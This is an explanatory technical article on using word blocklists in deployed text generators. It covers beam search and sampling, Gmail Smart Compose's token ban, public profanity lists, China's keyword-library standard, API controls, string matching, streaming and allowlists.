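# Blocklists in beam search: stopping offensive or unwanted words in deployed text generators

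## How a text generator picks words, and where a blocklist acts

In text generation, a blocklist is a list of words or phrases, called entries, that a system must not produce. Companies that build email assistants, translation services and code editors use blocklists to keep insults, profanity and words that would reflect badly on the product out of the text users see. The simplest way to use a blocklist is to search the text once it is complete. Some systems instead remove matching words while the model is still choosing among them, so the model has to continue with something else.

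Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests the next few words as someone types an email, is the standard example of the earlier intervention. In 2019, Google's engineers described how it works, with one sentence on how they handled unwanted words. Understanding that sentence requires some idea of how such a system chooses words.

### Tokens, logits and decoding

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

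p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose someone has typed "See you", and only three continuations have a real chance: "tomorrow" with a logit of 0.47, "at" with 0.34 and "soon" with 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

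At this point the model has finished its computation, but no word has been chosen. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) warns against saying that a model predicts the "next best word", because it produces a whole set of probabilities, and picking from them is a separate decision with its own rules. Repeating that decision token after token is called decoding. Because decoding is separate from the model, a blocklist is easy to add. Changing the decoding leaves the model's trained parameters untouched, according to Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, a guide to a widely used open-source library of language models.

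Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. After "See you", it picks "tomorrow" (probability 0.40) over "at" (0.35). If the most likely next token is "morning", at 0.45, then "tomorrow morning" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. But if "noon" follows "at" with a probability of 0.90, "at noon" has a higher probability, 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315. Greedy decoding misses it because it discarded "at" in the first step. It also tends to produce flat text and fall into loops, because each likely choice makes the same choice more likely again.

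Beam search is the usual remedy for the first of these faults. It keeps several partial texts, called hypotheses, and the number it keeps is the beam width. At each step it extends every hypothesis by one token, ranks all the results together and discards those below the cut. With a beam width of 2, the search above keeps both "tomorrow" and "at", drops "soon", and finds "at noon" one step later. Hugging Face's *Guiding Text Generation with Constrained Beam Search* summarizes the procedure as "Branch out, rank, reduce, and repeat". Without the reduction, the number of possible texts would multiply at every step. However, beam search can miss the most probable text if the opening of that text falls below the cut.

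Random sampling draws each token according to its probability instead of searching for the most probable text. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.45 comes up 45% of the time. Implausible tokens have tiny probabilities, but there are many of them. If they add up to 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one. Systems therefore usually cut off this tail before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, often 90% or 95%. Either way, the system then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which is called renormalisation.

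### Smart Compose

Smart Reply, an earlier Gmail feature, chose automatic replies from a fairly small allowlist, a human-curated list of the only outputs the system may produce. Smart Compose has no such list. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that Google trained on about eight billion English messages and that can continue a sentence with any combination of words from its 50,000-word vocabulary. A generator like this can therefore write things that no editor has approved.

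The model's input is what the user has typed so far, the subject line, the previous email, the date and time, and the user's locale. It runs on almost every keystroke. Google wanted at least 90% of requests to finish in under 60 milliseconds, and this limit shaped most of the design. Chen and colleagues found that Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, predicted text better than the older recurrent networks but were slower. The largest Transformer in the timing test took about four times as long per suggestion as the smallest recurrent network. The team judged the heavier models unfit for production.

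The search is a beam search with two settings, *m* and *k*, instead of one. The system keeps the *m* best candidate sequences in a heap, a data structure that orders its items by score. It extends each candidate by its *k* most likely next tokens, adds all the extensions to the heap and prunes the heap back to *m*. When a candidate reaches a sentence punctuation mark, a special end token or a maximum length, it is complete and joins the set of finished suggestions. The search stops when no new candidates appear.

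The generator ranks candidates by length-normalised log probability. Each extra token multiplies a sequence's probability by a number below one, so ranking by raw probability would favour short suggestions. The simplest correction is to divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. "At noon", with a probability of 0.315, scores −1.16 / 2 = −0.58. A five-token suggestion whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a lower total probability, 0.168, but scores −1.78 / 5 = −0.36 and ranks higher.

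The same score also serves as a measure of confidence. Smart Compose shows only its top suggestion, and only if the score is above a threshold, which the team set according to how often they wanted suggestions to appear.

The system also applies its own rules during decoding. If the user has stopped in the middle of a word, the first step of the search considers only words that begin with those letters. After "I will work on T", it may propose "Thursday" or "Tuesday" but not "Friday", however probable "Friday" is. A setting limits how many steps the search may run. The system can also drop tokens that Google considers "offensive or otherwise undesirable for product reasons".

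Chen and colleagues write nothing else about it. They do not print the list or give its length, and they report no measurements of it, such as how often the search meets a listed token, what users would have seen without the ban, or whether the ban made suggestions worse. Their wording, "can be dropped", describes only an option. The sentence is good evidence that a product with more than a billion users had a place for a blocklist inside its beam search, but it is no evidence of how well the blocklist worked.

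### Four places for a word list

Decoding is one of four points at which a list of words can act on a text generator.

The earliest place a blocklist can act is the training data, which engineers can search to delete or replace whatever matches. Google did something similar for Smart Compose, though for a different purpose, when it replaced rare words, personal names, web addresses and phone numbers with placeholder tokens before training. A model will rarely generate a word that almost never appeared in its training data. But the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so the model can still generate the word as long as the tokens for it exist.

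A blocklist can also screen the user's input, and the system can generate nothing if it finds a match. In Gmail, a separate service decides whether a message is eligible for Smart Compose before it opens a session with the server. Chen and colleagues do not give the criteria, so the service may or may not check for particular words. Because an input check runs before the model generates anything, it cannot catch an unwanted word that the model produces after an ordinary opening.

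During decoding, the system applies the blocklist to candidate tokens before adding them to the text. The bluntest method is a hard ban, which gives a token zero probability, in practice by setting its logit to minus infinity before the softmax. Blocking in beam search is a form of hard ban.

The last place a blocklist can act is on the finished output. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool from JetBrains, a maker of programming editors, in which a small model runs on the programmer's own computer and uses beam search to propose the rest of a line. Once the search has collected its finished hypotheses, a filter removes those that contain profanity, secrets such as access keys, or dangerous commands such as one that deletes a database. Further filters remove low-scoring suggestions and code that fails checks, and the programmer sees the best-scoring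 suggestion that remains. The blocklist acts outside the beam search but benefits from it, because the search supplies several candidates and the tool may still have one to show after the filter removes another.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a blocklist acts during the search or after it. For example, Google also removed Smart Compose suggestions that contained a gender pronoun, but Chen and colleagues don't specify at which stage.

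### Where beam search is still in use

Beam search dates from the 1970s, but conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned it by 2026, according to Aboulalaâ, who names top-p sampling as the default in the deployed chat systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Beam search looks for the most probable text, which turns out to be dull and is often short and repetitive. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise find it less suited to dialogue and stories than to translation and summaries, where the length of the answer is easier to predict.

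Beam search with a width of 4 to 10 still predominates in production translation systems, according to Stap's *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) puts typical small widths at 3 to 5 and cites evidence that beam search also suits translation by current large language models. Speech recognition relies on beam search too. *Beyond WER* (2025) describes it as the usual decoding method for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. In *Seewo's Submission to MLC-SLM* (2025), a competition entry, the error rate fell from 16.72% with plain sampling to 14.04% with a beam of width 10. The entry's best result, 12.73%, came from a mixture of the two methods.

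Beam search is also used in tools that help people type. *FUTO Swipe* (2026) uses it to turn finger movements across a keyboard into words. JetBrains had bundled its beam-search completion into all its editors by 2024, and those editors still offered offline completion from a small on-device model when *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) appeared. Smart Compose is still available in English, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, but Google does not explain there how the feature decodes today.

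Beam width determines how many other hypotheses a generator can turn to when a blocklist rules out its leading one. Production systems keep the width small, and a translator with a width of 4 has at most three alternatives. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026) reports little gain in translation quality beyond that width, while running time grows almost in proportion to the width. The swipe keyboard benefits from far wider beams. Its first guess for English was right 88.74% of the time at width 10 and 92.94% at width 100, after which it barely improved.

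### The same ban under sampling

A hard ban does not depend on beam search. Hugging Face treats changes to the logits and the choice of decoding strategy as independent settings, and samplers already exclude tokens routinely. Aboulalaâ notes that a system can apply top-k or top-p truncation by setting the logits of excluded tokens to minus infinity before the draw. A blocklist adds a few more tokens to the excluded set, and the sampler draws from the rest.

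Sampling and beam search behave differently when a blocklist bans a phrase but not its first word. Suppose the blocklist contains "silly goose" but not "silly". A sampler that has generated "Don't be a silly" has no alternative text to switch to. It must continue from "silly" without "goose", even if every other continuation is awkward, unless its designers have added backtracking, which returns to the point where the phrase began and chooses a different token there. A beam search at the same point may also be keeping "Don't be late" and "Don't worry about it" as hypotheses. The ban removes the best continuation of "Don't be a silly" and so lowers that hypothesis's score, which means one of the others can overtake it without any added mechanism such as backtracking.

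This helps less when the rival hypotheses are similar, and hypotheses in a beam tend to be. Wang and colleagues describe a variant that researchers devised to counter this, diverse beam search, which splits the beam into groups and rewards differences between them. If all four hypotheses begin "Don't be a silly", the ban affects all four at once. Gmail's Smart Compose, unlike a translator or a chat assistant, can also suggest nothing. It does so when the ban leaves only candidates too weak to clear the confidence threshold, provided the system does not rescale their scores upwards afterwards.

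## Choosing the entries and keeping the list current

### What to forbid

A team starting a blocklist has to decide which harms to prevent, and existing lists differ on this. Google banned expletives and racial slurs from its predictive products, according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, a Reuters story from late 2018. *wordfilter*, a small module for text generators by the programmer Darius Kazemi, blocks slurs and words such as "idiot" and "lunatic" but allows most ordinary swearing, because Kazemi is concerned with language that demeans people rather than vulgarity. A team can also look beyond its own taste. IFTAS, a group that supports online moderators, points to a guide by the British broadcasting regulator Ofcom on how the public regards particular words.

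Google's ban also covered business rivals and tragic events. Neither subject is offensive, and a user may have good reason to write about either, but in a suggestion the company's software brings the subject up. Shutterstock, a stock-image company, made *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) to filter its search suggestions and recommendations. The list's test for an entry reflects the same distinction: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A blocklist for suggestions can be strict because users can still type the words themselves. A blocklist for a translator can't be as strict, because the blocked word may be the correct translation.

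Each language needs its own entries. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, told Reuters that "in each language, the net of inappropriateness has to cover something different". Google had workers outside the United States look for local problems as it prepared to extend Smart Compose to four more languages.

The team must also choose between listing single words and phrases, because many insults are also ordinary words. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) distinguishes words that are offensive in any context from words that are offensive only in some. The first kind can be listed as they are. For the second, *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes Meta's translation model for some 200 languages and the accompanying word lists, recommends listing a short phrase, usually of no more than three words. Listing "silly goose" instead of "goose"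 lets the generator use "goose" in emails about farming, but it also allows "you goose" and any other insulting phrase that isn't listed.

Finding candidates for the list is a separate job from approving them. At Google in 2018, the AI ethics team wrote tests for bias, and a spam and abuse team looked for embarrassing outputs as a hacker or journalist might. Someone then has to weigh the benefit of blocking each candidate against the good suggestions that blocking it would remove, as the Smart Compose team did with pronouns.

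### The pronoun ban in Smart Compose

In January 2018, a research scientist at Google was writing about an upcoming meeting with an investor when Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Chen and colleagues report that when the text mentioned a nurse instead, the model suggested "Did you want to meet her". The model had learned from billions of emails written in a world where most investors are men and most nurses are women.

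The team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds, but none proved unbiased or worthwhile, according to Paul Lambert, Gmail's product manager. They then removed every suggestion with a gendered pronoun. Lambert said this affected fewer than 1% of cases where Smart Compose would have made a suggestion. Google applied the same policy to Smart Reply, and LinkedIn told Reuters that it also avoided gendered pronouns in its suggested replies.

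The argument for the ban is that a wrong pronoun can insult the person the email is about, while a missing suggestion only makes the user type a few more characters. The ban also covers every occupation, whereas a rule about investors and nurses would not have covered engineers.

The Next Web's *Google disables some Gmail smart suggestions* (2018) criticized Google for turning off gendered pronoun suggestions instead of fixing the bias behind them. The ban left the model's gender associations in place, and such associations can also affect words that aren't on a blocklist. For example, Reuters noted that predictive keyboards from Google and Apple completed "police" as "policeman" and "sales" as "salesman". The ban also removed correct suggestions, such as "she" when the previous email had used that pronoun for the investor.

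The objection describes the model fairly, but it doesn't identify a fix that Google could have shipped in 2018. Chen and colleagues were still looking for one a year later. The 1% figure is Google's own, but even if the true share were several times higher, the ban would do little harm to a feature that can simply show nothing. A translation tool doesn't have that option, because withholding every translation with a pronoun would often leave the user with nothing. When Google Translate turned a gender-neutral Turkish phrase into "he's a soldier", for example, the user still needed a translation. AI experts instead asked translation companies to show several possible translations with a disclaimer.

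The case is weaker evidence about beam search because Chen and colleagues describe removing *suggestions*, which doesn't necessarily mean banning the pronouns as tokens. If a filter removes "Do you want to meet him?", the user sees another suggestion or none, whereas banning "him" during the search may produce a different ending to the sentence, perhaps with "them".

### Public lists and how people made them

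Shutterstock's list is probably the easiest to find, and people now use it for purposes far from the original one. It comes in 28 versions, including separate ones for French and Canadian French and one for Klingon. The English version has 403 words, according to *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024). Shutterstock admits that the choice of words is subjective and invites anyone to add more. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how engineers later used the list to remove web pages from C4, a large collection of training text. Audits have since measured the side effects. garak, a tool for testing language models, searches their output for words from the English version.

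The original list is no longer maintained, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges it with many others. The new version has over 50,000 words in 75 languages, but coverage is uneven, with 12,996 entries for English and 11 for Tetum, a language of East Timor. Spelling variants account for much of the English total. The files for other languages leave out every word that appears in the English file, so anyone who downloads only the German file will miss the English swear words that German speakers have borrowed.

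The Carnegie Mellon list comes from Luis von Ahn's research group. According to *Bad words*, a software package that includes it, the list has 1,383 English terms, many of which most people would not find offensive, but is "a good start". In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) studied speech recognisers that put rude words into the subtitles of children's videos. They combined the Carnegie Mellon list with 76 taboo words that researchers had heard young children use, then searched for all these words in the subtitles of 57 films rated suitable for every age. They removed the words that appeared often, since these probably have harmless uses, as "killer" does in "killer whale". A product team can prune its own blocklist in the same way, using any text it already considers acceptable.

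The *cuss* list builds on the Carnegie Mellon words. It keeps doubtful entries but rates each from 0 to 2 for how likely it is to be profanity. "Beaver" gets a 0 and "addict" a 1. A team could ban only the words rated 2 and give those rated 1 a soft penalty, which lowers a token's score without ruling the token out.

ParlAI, Meta's toolkit for dialogue research, has its own word list for detecting offensive language. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) tested chatbots with this kind of string matcher, but only alongside two toxicity classifiers, which are models that score whole texts.

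Combining lists adds fewer words than their sizes suggest. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* merged Shutterstock's 403 words with a separate list of 958 and ended up with only 965, because all but seven of Shutterstock's words were already on the longer list.

Meta's Toxicity-200, the set of lists in *No Language Left Behind*, is the most carefully documented of these resources. Professional translators started from an English list and used a template that gave each word's part of speech, its register and a reference to the dictionary definition of its offensive sense. The template had space for inflected forms, phrases to replace ambiguous words, and insults with no English equivalent. A second translator could then review the result. The median list has 143 entries, but a few languages with many word endings raise the average to 271. The shortest list has 36 entries and the longest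 6,078.

*No Language Left Behind* acknowledges that this method has a bias. Almost every list began as a translation from mostly American English, and translators who feel obliged to translate every entry may supply words that nobody uses as insults. Meta's team began asking translators first whether their language had a direct equivalent. Insults that exist only in the translator's language were harder to cover. When translators could add entries freely, the lists became noisy, so the team capped suggestions at around forty.

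Meta built the lists to detect insults that a translation adds to a harmless original, and warned against assuming they could be used to suppress a model's output. A detector can flag a medical article for a person to review, but banning the listed words during decoding would prevent the model from translating the article properly.

Language models have made large lists easy to produce. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) built a dictionary of 31,783 words in eight languages by using OpenAI's GPT-4o to extend existing lists and translate the English and Chinese words. The dictionary's 14 categories range from hate to gambling and politics. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) started with 50 English profanities, searched for related words in four more languages, and asked native speakers to remove anything that was not unambiguously profane.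 Only 203 entries remained across all five languages. For a hard ban, the short list is the safer start, because every doubtful entry will block acceptable text.

A strict blocklist does less damage when it filters training data than when it filters a generator's output, because other text can usually replace what it removes from the data. *Fietje* (2024), on a Dutch language model, describes a filter that discarded every document containing a listed word. The list included "zak", which can be an insult but usually means a bag or a pocket. The developer accepted the loss to get wide coverage. In a Dutch email assistant, the same entry would block a suggestion that mentioned a bag of potatoes.

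### China's rules for keyword libraries

China's national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week. The standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

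The library has to cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and promoting obscenity, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age, and each needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, a quarter of the smallest permitted library, and providers can decide how to distribute the rest.

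The numbers appear in an appendix marked "for Reference", which explains how to assess a service. Keywords are one of the methods it lists for spot-checking training data and model output. An earlier technical document, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had a separate clause on the keyword library in its main text.

The main text of the 2025 standard still requires keyword checks but sets no size for the keyword list. Providers must use keywords, classification models and other means to screen what users type. A service that runs on the user's own device must review generated text with technologies such as keyword libraries, keep safety logs, and update the libraries regularly when the device is online. These clauses do not require the check to happen during decoding, so a filter on the finished text would satisfy them.

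The appendix also discourages crude blocking. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system, ethnicity, gender and health, so a service that refused every question containing a keyword on these subjects would probably fail.

### Maintenance

The entries a blocklist most predictably lacks are inflected forms of words. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* notes that lists often include several forms of one word and miss some forms of another. The problem is largest in languages with many endings, which is why Toxicity-200 has 2,534 entries for Czech and 2,004 for Polish. Generating all the forms of an entry by rule and having a native speaker delete the wrong ones is more reliable than adding forms as they come to mind.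 The remaining forms can then be expanded into token sequences automatically. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, links each of the more than 1,600 English entries on its list to a base form, so that an editor can review or remove the variants together.

New slang is hard to predict, and Sood, Antin and Churchill found in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection* that list-based systems failed to keep up with it. They studied what people write, but a generator also picks up new words when its developers retrain it on recent text. A change of model is therefore a good time to review the blocklist, even if no user has complained.

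Words also change meaning. An ordinary technical term can become an insult, and an insult can fade until only older readers notice it. Entries for tragic events go out of date fastest. If a company blocks a town's name after a disaster there, residents will want it suggested again long before anyone remembers to remove the entry. An expiry date solves this by removing the entry unless someone renews it. For slurs, a review date is safer, because the ban stays in force until someone decides to lift it.

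Reviewers should be native speakers, preferably more than one for each language. This is easy to arrange for French, but *No Language Left Behind* warns that less widely spoken languages have few professionals to choose from, and that one person's outlook can shape the whole list.

Version control, which records who changed what and when, lets a team check which list was in use when a user complained and undo a bad change quickly. Logging each hit, meaning each time an entry blocks something, helps the team see which entries matter. An entry that suddenly gets thousands of hits is probably blocking ordinary text, and one with no hits for a year may be unnecessary.

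In beam search, every listed token has some probability at every step, so the log should count only cases where the ban made a practical difference, for instance where the token was among the *k* most likely extensions. Privacy also limits what the log can contain. Chen and colleagues report that nobody on the Smart Compose project could look at the underlying emails. A log for such a product can record the blocklist entry, the date and the version of the list without storing the sentence.

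Companies also have to decide whether to publish the list. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also circulates a catalogue of slurs and shows people what the filter misses. NYU's *Banned* reports that GitHub stored the 1,170 words on the blocklist of its coding assistant, Copilot, only in scrambled form. Meta published its Toxicity-200 word lists. It acknowledged that others could use them for censorship or to attack classifiers, but reasoned that such people probably had similar lists already. A company that doesn't publish its list can still publish its categories, the number of entries in each and a way to challenge a ban, and let outside reviewers see the words.

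### A record for each entry

Many public lists are plain text files with one word per line, so the reason for an entry is lost as soon as the person who added it leaves. Oxford University Press developed a fuller format for two lists aimed at web and email filters, with 4,500 words and expressions in all. It grades each term by type and strength, marks whether it stands alone or belongs to a fixed phrase, and adds a recommendation on screening. A product team also needs to know who is responsible for an entry and when to look at it again. A record for a mild British insult could look like this:

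| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Term | "you muppet" |
| Reason | Mild insult; an email assistant should not suggest it |
| Language | English (United Kingdom) |
| Matching rule | Whole phrase, in upper or lower case, including the plural "you muppets"; never "muppet" alone |
| Owner | Lead reviewer for British English |
| Review date | June 1, 2027 |

The matching rule still allows "muppet" in emails about the television puppets. If the owner later finds "what a muppet" among the model's logged suggestions, they can add that phrase as a second entry without banning the word itself.

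## Choosing where the check runs

A team can use a blocklist to ban words during decoding or to search the finished text. It can also replace the blocklist with an allowlist, or run the output through a toxicity classifier and withhold whatever scores too high. The choice depends on how much delay the product can tolerate and what it can show the user when a check fires. The team's access to the model often rules out some options from the start.

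### Who can ban a token

A decoding ban changes the model's scores, or logits, before the decoder chooses a token, so the operator must control that step. Google had this control over Smart Compose. Chen and colleagues report that specialised chips did most of the model's arithmetic while an ordinary processor handled the bookkeeping of the beam search. Code that already sorts candidates can drop a few with very little delay, which matters when the limit is 60 milliseconds. The search continues with other words, so the user doesn't notice the ban.

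A ban applied during beam search takes effect before the rest of the sentence is generated. After "Look at that", a ban on "goose" blocks the word whether the sentence would have been about a bird or a colleague.

Teams that run an open model on their own machines have the same control as Google. Hugging Face's library and vLLM, a program for serving language models, both let them change the logits. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) used vLLM with a custom logits processor, code that edits the scores before the system picks each token. vLLM also accepts a list of allowed tokens with each request, but that list can't change while the model is writing. A fixed list is enough to ban single tokens, since the operator can allow all the others, but banning the phrase "silly goose" requires a processor because the ban on "goose" applies only after "silly".

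Customers of a hosted model can use only the controls in the provider's API, the interface that receives their requests. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes one called logit_bias, which adds a number from −100 to 100 to the logit of any token the customer names. In the earlier "See you" example, "tomorrow" had a logit of 0.47 and a probability of 0.40. A bias of −1 is a soft penalty that lowers the probability to about 0.20. A bias of −100 lowers it to about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is low enough to work as a hard ban. Customers must name tokens by their numbers in the model's vocabulary, so they first have to convert a list of words into those numbers.

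Many recent models don't accept this parameter. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists logit_bias as unsupported on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Its documentation covers models up to GPT-5.5, from April 2026. OpenAI still includes the parameter in its own reference but warns that support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. OpenAI also recommends a different interface for new projects, and the reference for that interface, *Create a model response*, doesn't list a token bias parameter.

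OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers its newest generation of models, tells developers to remove several sampling settings when reasoning is on. The guide doesn't mention logit_bias, but two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, can't run with reasoning off. A team building on a hosted reasoning model should therefore assume that it can't ban tokens until a test request shows that it can. The same test is worth running on each Anthropic and Google model with reasoning on.

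A customer without access to the logits can still ask the model to avoid certain words. The GPT-6 guide suggests a prompt that does this for stock phrases and words such as "delve" and "leverage". Unlike a hard ban, an instruction doesn't prevent the model from generating a word, so a team that must never show that word still needs to check the output.

### Matching the finished text

String matching works on text from any model, even one the operator knows nothing about. It compares letters, so it doesn't matter which tokens the model used to spell a word. It can also check the words on both sides of a match. The search is quick, but it can't start until there is text to search, and replacing a rejected text means generating another.

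JetBrains avoids that second wait by filtering several finished hypotheses and showing the best one left. GitHub's Copilot also checks finished completions. A customer of a hosted chat model usually has only one text to check. OpenAI notes that its newer models reject requests that specify the number of alternative answers, so a customer who wants another answer has to send a second request.

Microsoft sells string matching as part of Azure. A 2024 version of its *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes lists of up to 10,000 terms, each either an exact string or a regular expression, a pattern that can match many spellings. The customer can apply a list to prompts, to the model's completions or to both, and can add Microsoft's ready-made English profanity list. New terms take effect in about five minutes, so a team can respond to an embarrassing output the same day without changing the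 model.

If the prompt contains a match, the API returns an error and no answer. A match in the completion cuts the answer off, but the API still reports success and gives the content filter as the reason for stopping. Software that checks only for errors could therefore show half a sentence as the whole answer. In Microsoft's sample response, the model has generated 75 tokens but the customer receives no text.

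Azure AI Content Safety, a separate Microsoft service, checks any text a customer sends it, so it also works with models from other companies. It reports which entry matched and leaves the customer to decide what to do. A customer can have up to 10,000 terms across all lists, with up to 128 characters per term. The instructions include the sample entry "bleed", which would also match advice about a nosebleed if the service matches parts of words.

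BanList, a component from the software company Guardrails AI (2024), allows for small differences in spelling. It measures them by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single characters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one string into another. The default limit is 1, so the entry "codename" also matches "code name". Guardrails AI recommends the tool for keeping internal project names out of a chatbot's answers. This kind of matching suits rare names better than everyday words, since an entry for "goose" would also match "loose" and "moose".

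The operator chooses what BanList does after a match, such as prompting the model again or returning nothing. The default, "noop", takes no action, so unless the operator changes that setting, BanList detects banned words but doesn't block them.

OpenAI's older chat interface also offers stop sequences, a control that falls between matching and banning. A customer can name up to four, and when the model produces one, it stops writing and the returned text omits the sequence. Four phrases are far too few for a profanity list, but they might cover a product's most embarrassing mistakes if users can tolerate answers that end abruptly.

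### When the text is already on the screen

Chat assistants usually stream their answers, displaying text while the model is still writing it. If a blocklist entry is "silly goose", the user has read "silly" by the time "goose" arrives. The same can happen with a single word, because the model may write it as several tokens, and the first may be visible before the rest are written.

One solution is to show the text slightly late. If the longest entry is five tokens long, the system can hold back the latest four, and no part of a listed phrase will appear before the match is complete. At 50 tokens per second, the delay is 0.08 seconds, which few readers would notice. This works only if the entries have a maximum length. A regular expression may match a phrase with any number of words in the middle, in which case no fixed delay is long enough.

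Classifiers need more text than string matching does, because whether half a sentence seems harmless or hostile can depend on how it ends. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns that partial completions may be harder to evaluate. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes. By default, Azure holds back each chunk of text until it has passed the filters. The asynchronous mode displays text immediately and filters it afterwards, so the customer's software must be able to remove words that the user may have already read. Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries. Late removal works poorly for offensive words in particular, because it draws attention to them.

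A hard ban during decoding keeps a banned token from ever reaching the screen. It also works for a banned phrase that begins with "silly", provided the model can follow "silly" with another word. Backtracking is harder to combine with streaming, because the system may need to return to a point in the text that is already on display.

Beam search has a similar difficulty because the leading hypothesis can change at any step, which would change the words on the screen. Smart Compose shows a suggestion only after the search is complete, so it can check the whole phrase first.

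### Letting a classifier decide

A toxicity classifier can catch an insult made entirely of ordinary words, which no blocklist can do. It can also allow a medical sentence that contains a word on the blocklist. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes classification models that check both the prompt and the completion on Azure. OpenAI offers a moderation model that customers can call separately or as part of a request for text.

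OpenAI's moderation model gives each category of harm a score from 0 to 1 and flags the text if it seems harmful. The text model still generates as usual, and the customer's software decides whether to display the result. When an answer streams, the scores arrive only after the full text is available. A customer who wants to check the scores before displaying anything must make the user wait for the complete answer, which may take many seconds for a long one.

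The categories include harassment, hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence and illicit acts, but they leave out much of what companies put on blocklists. None covers swearing as such, a competitor's name or a recent disaster that the company doesn't want to mention. The model can also flag a polite refusal because it discusses the harmful request. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals instead of blocking text automatically, and warns that thresholds may need adjusting when it updates the model.

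A product can use both a blocklist and classifiers, since they catch different things. Azure AI Content Safety has a setting that stops the analysis as soon as a blocklist entry matches, so the classifiers don't run on text that the product will reject anyway. This saves little computation if matches are rare.

### Listing what the system may write

With an allowlist, a system can output only what people have approved in advance. Gmail's Smart Reply worked this way. According to Chen and colleagues, a model assigned probabilities to the approved replies for each incoming email. It ran only once per message, so it had more time than Smart Compose. Users never saw an unapproved phrase, but an approved one can still be wrong for the occasion, such as "Sounds great!" in reply to news of a funeral.

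The method also works for sets too large for people to read, as long as a database can define them. Fang and colleagues describe a search engine that Uber Eats is building, in which a language model generates a whole page of results and identifies each restaurant or other store by a sequence of five tokens. About 2 × 10¹⁶ such sequences are possible, but only about a million belong to real stores, so a blocklist of the rest would be impractical.

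The system keeps the real store identifiers in a trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token. At every step, it allows only tokens that lead to at least one store that delivers to the customer and isn't already on the page. The model can't get stuck halfway through an identifier, because the system checks that a branch has a valid ending before the model enters it. When the team removed the trie and its indexes, the pages still looked well formed, but none of the stores on them existed.

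The first version took about five times as long per token as unconstrained decoding. The team attributes most of the delay to the main processor and the graphics chip waiting for each other. A redesign cut this to about 1.7 times as long. It moved the trie search to the main processor, where it could run while the graphics chip computed the next scores. The largest gain came from combining two further changes, looking up the trie in plain arrays and sending all the lists of allowed tokens to the graphics chip in one transfer per step. These figures come from a small model of 0.6 billion parameters under light load, where an unconstrained token takes only about 2 milliseconds. A larger model takes longer over each token, so the same check would probably slow it proportionally less. A blocklist of single tokens should add much less time than either version, because the banned set never changes.

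Customers of hosted models can use allowlists too. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature makes an answer match a format that the customer supplies, and the format can restrict a field to a fixed set of values. OpenAI still supports the feature on the GPT-6 models, so a customer who can't ban tokens on one of these models can instead limit it to, say, twenty approved replies.

### Matching the check to the product

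The table is for products that need open-ended text. If a few hundred replies are enough, an allowlist is safer for any of the three.

| Product | Main check | What the user sees when it fires | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion tool | Hard ban during decoding, if the team runs the model; otherwise string matching before display | A different suggestion, or none | String matching on the finished suggestion |
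| Translator | String matching on the finished translation, compared with the source text | Another translation, or the same one with a warning | A new search with the word banned, if the source contains no equivalent |
| Chat assistant | Toxicity classifier on text held back in chunks | A short delay, then a replacement message or a new answer | String matching for names and phrases that the classifier's categories leave out |

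## Turning listed words into token sequences

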